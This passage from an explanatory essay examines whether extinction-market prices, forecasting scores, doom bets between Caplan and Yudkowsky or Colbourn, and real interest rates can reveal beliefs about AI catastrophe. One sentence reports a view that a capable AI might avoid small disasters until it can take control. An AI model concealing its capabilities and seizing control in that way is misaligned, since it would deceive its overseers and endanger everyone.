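Inferring a trader's belief from a price requires knowing m. At a price of 3 cents, the trader's belief is 1.5% if m is 2, 3% if m is 1, and 24% if m is 0.1. Traders may not know their own m, and it differs between them, since someone with a farm would need money for different things than someone with a bank balance.

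A low price therefore fits a worried crowd, an unworried one or a divided one. If traders have log utility and equal wealth, the price is the average of the prices at which each of them would be indifferent. All of these crowds produce a price of about 2.4 cents:

| Traders' beliefs | m | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| All 20% | 0.1 | 20% |
| All 2.4% | 1 | 2.4% |
| Half 1%, half 33% | 0.1 | 17% |

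Traders' beliefs about the probability of extinction do not affect the price of a contract on it. A NO contract pays in every outcome in which the trader is alive, so even someone who puts extinction at 90% has no financial reason to hold YES until the end. NO buyers only have to decide whether the return beats bank interest. With four years left and bank interest of 4%, any YES price below about 15 cents could persist, whether traders put extinction at 0.1% or 90%.

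### Manifold's extinction markets

The best-known extinction markets use play money. In September 2024, the price of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 was 7%, according to the related questions on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. That price is more than two years old, but the payout rule is still a problem because traders who bet on extinction can win mana, Manifold's play money, only if they are dead, as a LessWrong user called Scrooge McDuck points out.

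People buy YES anyway. Some may hope to sell at a higher price after alarming news, even if they don't expect extinction. Others probably want to state an opinion, which costs little with play money. Scrooge McDuck thinks such prices behave more like opinion polls, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of Manifold questions, calls them "mana-weighted polls".

These markets are poor polls, though. The respondents choose themselves, those who bet more mana count for more, and only one of the two answers can earn a profit. A second market on the same page suggests that the last problem matters. It also asked about extinction by 2030, but it was set to resolve N/A in 2027, which normally means that everyone gets a refund. Betting NO there couldn't earn anything, and the price was 12%, compared with 7% in the first market. The two markets may have had different traders, but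 we would expect this difference if the chance of a profit on NO lowers the price.

A market on a smaller catastrophe only partly avoids the problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025, with seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone, commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The contract could pay only in the narrower case where AI kills half a billion people and Manifold keeps running. Suppose a trader gives the event a 10% chance, expects nobody to survive in nine out of ten such cases, and thinks a dollar would keep its usual value in the tenth. The average m is then 0.1, and YES is worth about 1 cent.

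Some markets can never pay their traders. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* can resolve only after extinction. It had nine traders and a price of 55% for Anthropic. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has a more sensible design, because its rules cancel the market if humanity dies out. Traders then need to think only about futures in which they can collect, so the prices contain no information about how likely extinction is.

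### Points instead of money

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, but they can't enjoy points or prizes after extinction either. Suppose they face the scoring rule from earlier, and a penalty matters only m times as much after the event. A forecaster who reports r then wants to minimize:

qm(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

The best report is r = qm / (qm + 1 − q), which is the same formula as for the price. If m is zero, the forecaster should report zero, whatever they believe.

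People don't seem to follow this incentive closely. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, describes a Metaculus question on whether an extreme disaster caused by AI would wipe out most of humanity. The community's estimate was 50%, with lower and upper quantiles of individual forecasts at 15% and 87.5%. Forecasters who cared only about their scores would have had reason to go much lower. Many probably answer honestly because they want to be useful or because few points are at stake. In that case the forecast depends on their goodwill, as a survey does, and the scoring adds little.

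### Smaller disasters and warning signs

Traders can collect winnings from a bet on a disaster that kills a thousand people, so Scrooge McDuck suggests estimating the risk of the worst AI disasters from the risk of smaller ones. This relies on a power law, a pattern in which the chance of a disaster falls by the same factor each time its size doubles. Plagues and wars roughly follow this pattern.

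Suppose a contract on AI killing at least 1,000 people costs 20 cents, and one on AI killing at least 100,000 costs 5 cents. The chance falls to a quarter when the number of deaths rises a hundredfold. Extending that pattern to 8 billion deaths gives an extinction risk of about 0.17%. If the second contract cost 4 cents instead, the estimate would be 0.08%, and if it cost 6 cents, 0.31%. In a thin market, a few dollars of trading could move the price that much and so change the estimate by a factor of four.

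The pattern itself is a bigger assumption, because it treats extinction as a very large accident. Many people who worry about extinction instead expect a capable AI to avoid causing small disasters until it can take control. If they are right, the price of a small disaster is nearly irrelevant to the risk of extinction.

Contracts on warning signs need a different assumption. Kendiukhov's list includes markets on whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year, and on whether there will be a military operation to slow down AI development. To get from such a price to the risk of catastrophe, we need to know how likely a catastrophe is with the warning sign and without it:

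chance of catastrophe = (chance of sign × risk with sign) + (chance of no sign × risk without it)

The price gives only the probability that the sign will occur, not the risk of catastrophe with or without it. If the sign is a military attack on data centres, it isn't even clear which of those two risks is larger. Governments would be more likely to attack if AI looked dangerous, but the attack might also remove the danger. Many of these markets are also illiquid, as Kendiukhov notes.

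### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays at the start. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can spend while the world still exists. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if non-aligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

If each had compared the bet with spending $100 in 2017 and found a dollar equally useful in both years, the bet would imply that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom, q, above 50% and Caplan put it below. Caplan would be giving up $100 for a 1 − q chance of $200, which is attractive only if q is below 50%. Yudkowsky would be taking the other side.

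But both could also save or borrow elsewhere. The bet amounts to a 13-year loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If the world ends, Yudkowsky would repay neither Caplan nor a bank, and Caplan would lose his $100 whether he had lent it to Yudkowsky or put it into shares. So the chance of doom doesn't affect how the bet compares with another loan or investment. Caplan should accept if his other investments would earn less than 5.5%, and Yudkowsky should accept if other loans would cost him more. They could make this bet even if they agreed on the chance of doom, whether 10% or zero.

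In 2026, Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 in exchange for $500 plus inflation in 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan calls this a much better deal for him because he doubles his money in less than four years, instead of the 12 he gives for the earlier bet (it was actually 13). The implied interest rate is more than 19% a year above inflation. Anyone who can borrow at a lower rate should turn down Colbourn's side of the bet, even if they are nearly certain of doom.

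Colbourn had already made a larger bet of this kind, on survival to the end of 2027. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* mentions crypto-backed loans at about 10%, though the rate could rise and the borrower could lose the collateral. The comments also discuss the bet's "signalling value". People who accept 19% when they could borrow at 10% are probably paying partly for publicity. These bets show that two people were willing to disagree in public, but the odds don't measure how far apart their beliefs are.

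Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that doomers would do so if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is 95% sure the world will end by 2030, but it is much weaker against moderate pessimism. Suppose a person can borrow for four years at 7% above inflation and would enjoy a dollar equally now or later. Each dollar borrowed costs $1.31 if the world survives, so borrowing makes sense only if the chance of doom is above 24%. Even then, lenders will limit the amount, and each extra dollar spent now adds less enjoyment than the one before.

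### What interest rates might reveal

If many people borrowed because they expected the world to end, interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates can therefore help forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which it defines as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

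Their argument covers good and bad outcomes. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save. People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them when they have many more. In both cases there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay more for it. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present to the future, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction raises ρ, and so the interest rate, by about the same amount.

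This gets round the problem with extinction contracts. Someone who borrows and spends gets the benefit before the catastrophe, as Yudkowsky did.

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher when expected growth was higher. This is reasonable evidence for the link at ordinary growth rates, but none of these countries has faced growth close to 30% a year.

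When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as a forum post in January 2023, real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. Their explanation was that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have since risen. In a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the US at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). It was about 3% in August (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Halperin considers such levels far too low for investors to be confident of 30% growth soon, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

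Real interest rates are an even weaker test of whether investors expect extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate. A constant risk of 1% a year, which amounts to a 26% chance of extinction over 30 years, would also add about one point. Real rates have moved by more than that for ordinary reasons, so today's rates don't rule out that investors see a substantial chance of extinction.

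### Objections to reading AI risk from bonds

**Few investors may think the risk is high.** An interest rate, like a contract price, gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose savers with log utility and 2% of the money think there is a 10% chance of extinction within a year, and the rest think there is none. The one-year rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, the same as if everyone thought the chance was 0.2%, so the rate doesn't reveal the spread of beliefs either.

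Investors who fear an AI catastrophe have limited capital. They could borrow more or bet on falling bond prices. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment rose from 3% to 4%, its price would fall by about 25%, so an investor who foresaw this could profit. But the bet is useful only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. Until then, the pessimist needs enough money to keep the bet open, and might lose all of it if rates fell first.

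**Other forces move interest rates.** Heavy borrowing raises them even if no lender has a view on AI. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government's deficit was about 6% of GDP.

Analysts disagree about which force matters most. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thinks investors may expect an AI productivity boom. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames government debt, because long-term yields stayed up when AI shares fell in early November. But one week of trading can't settle the question, and three weeks earlier 30-year yields had dropped by 0.10 percentage points in a day, which *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers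 Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed to worries about AI.

**Uncertainty lowers interest rates** because people save more when the future is risky. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from companies' spending on AI that expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, but with large risks. In their model, this combination raises the risk-free interest rate by only about half a percentage point. A small rise in rates is therefore compatible with expecting very fast growth.

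**Growth may not make money less useful.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves point out that if AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar could remain as valuable as ever. Expecting prosperity would then leave interest rates unchanged, but expecting extinction would still raise them.

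### Bond yields around AI releases

Another approach is to look at how bond yields move around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

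The simple theory predicts the opposite if good news about AI makes people expect faster growth or more danger. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. They find these figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For example, AI may enrich people who save most of their gains, which would increase the money available to lend.

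They also checked whether a change in the chance of extinction could fully explain the change in bond prices. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same proportion. But at longer maturities, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps expected inflation.

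The evidence is only suggestive. The average fall across all 30 releases is statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days once Andrews and Farboodi correct for testing many maturities. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

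### How to report a market's "probability of doom"

In September 2024, the price of a YES bet that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 was 7% on Manifold, where people bet play money. Nobody could collect on a correct YES bet, so the figure is closer to an informal poll than a market forecast. Neither it nor any other price discussed here supports the claim that "markets put the chance of human extinction from AI at 7%."

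A real-money price for a limited disaster would be easier to defend. Suppose a contract costs 6 cents and pays if an AI-caused accident kills at least 100 people in the United States before 2029. Almost every trader could collect and spend the money as usual, so m would be close to 1. A reporter could give the price, payout rule and trading volume, and say that the price suggests a low chance of such an accident. But the reporter could not conclude from this price that traders are unworried about extinction.

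In the Caplan bet, Yudkowsky took $100 and will owe $200 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030. These are the terms of a loan, so they don't show that he believed the odds of doom were even.

Reports about interest rates tend to be too confident in the other direction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) has an appendix headed "Investors forecast a low probability of transformative AGI by 2043". Low rates suggested that investors as a group weren't confident of explosive growth, but they didn't provide a probability. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in Andrews and Farboodi's title, but the July 2026 version of their paper concludes that investors may take the possibility seriously. The article headlined *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom* reports that yields typically moved by more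 than a tenth of a percentage point. A more accurate headline would be "Bond yields fell around AI releases, and economists aren't sure why".
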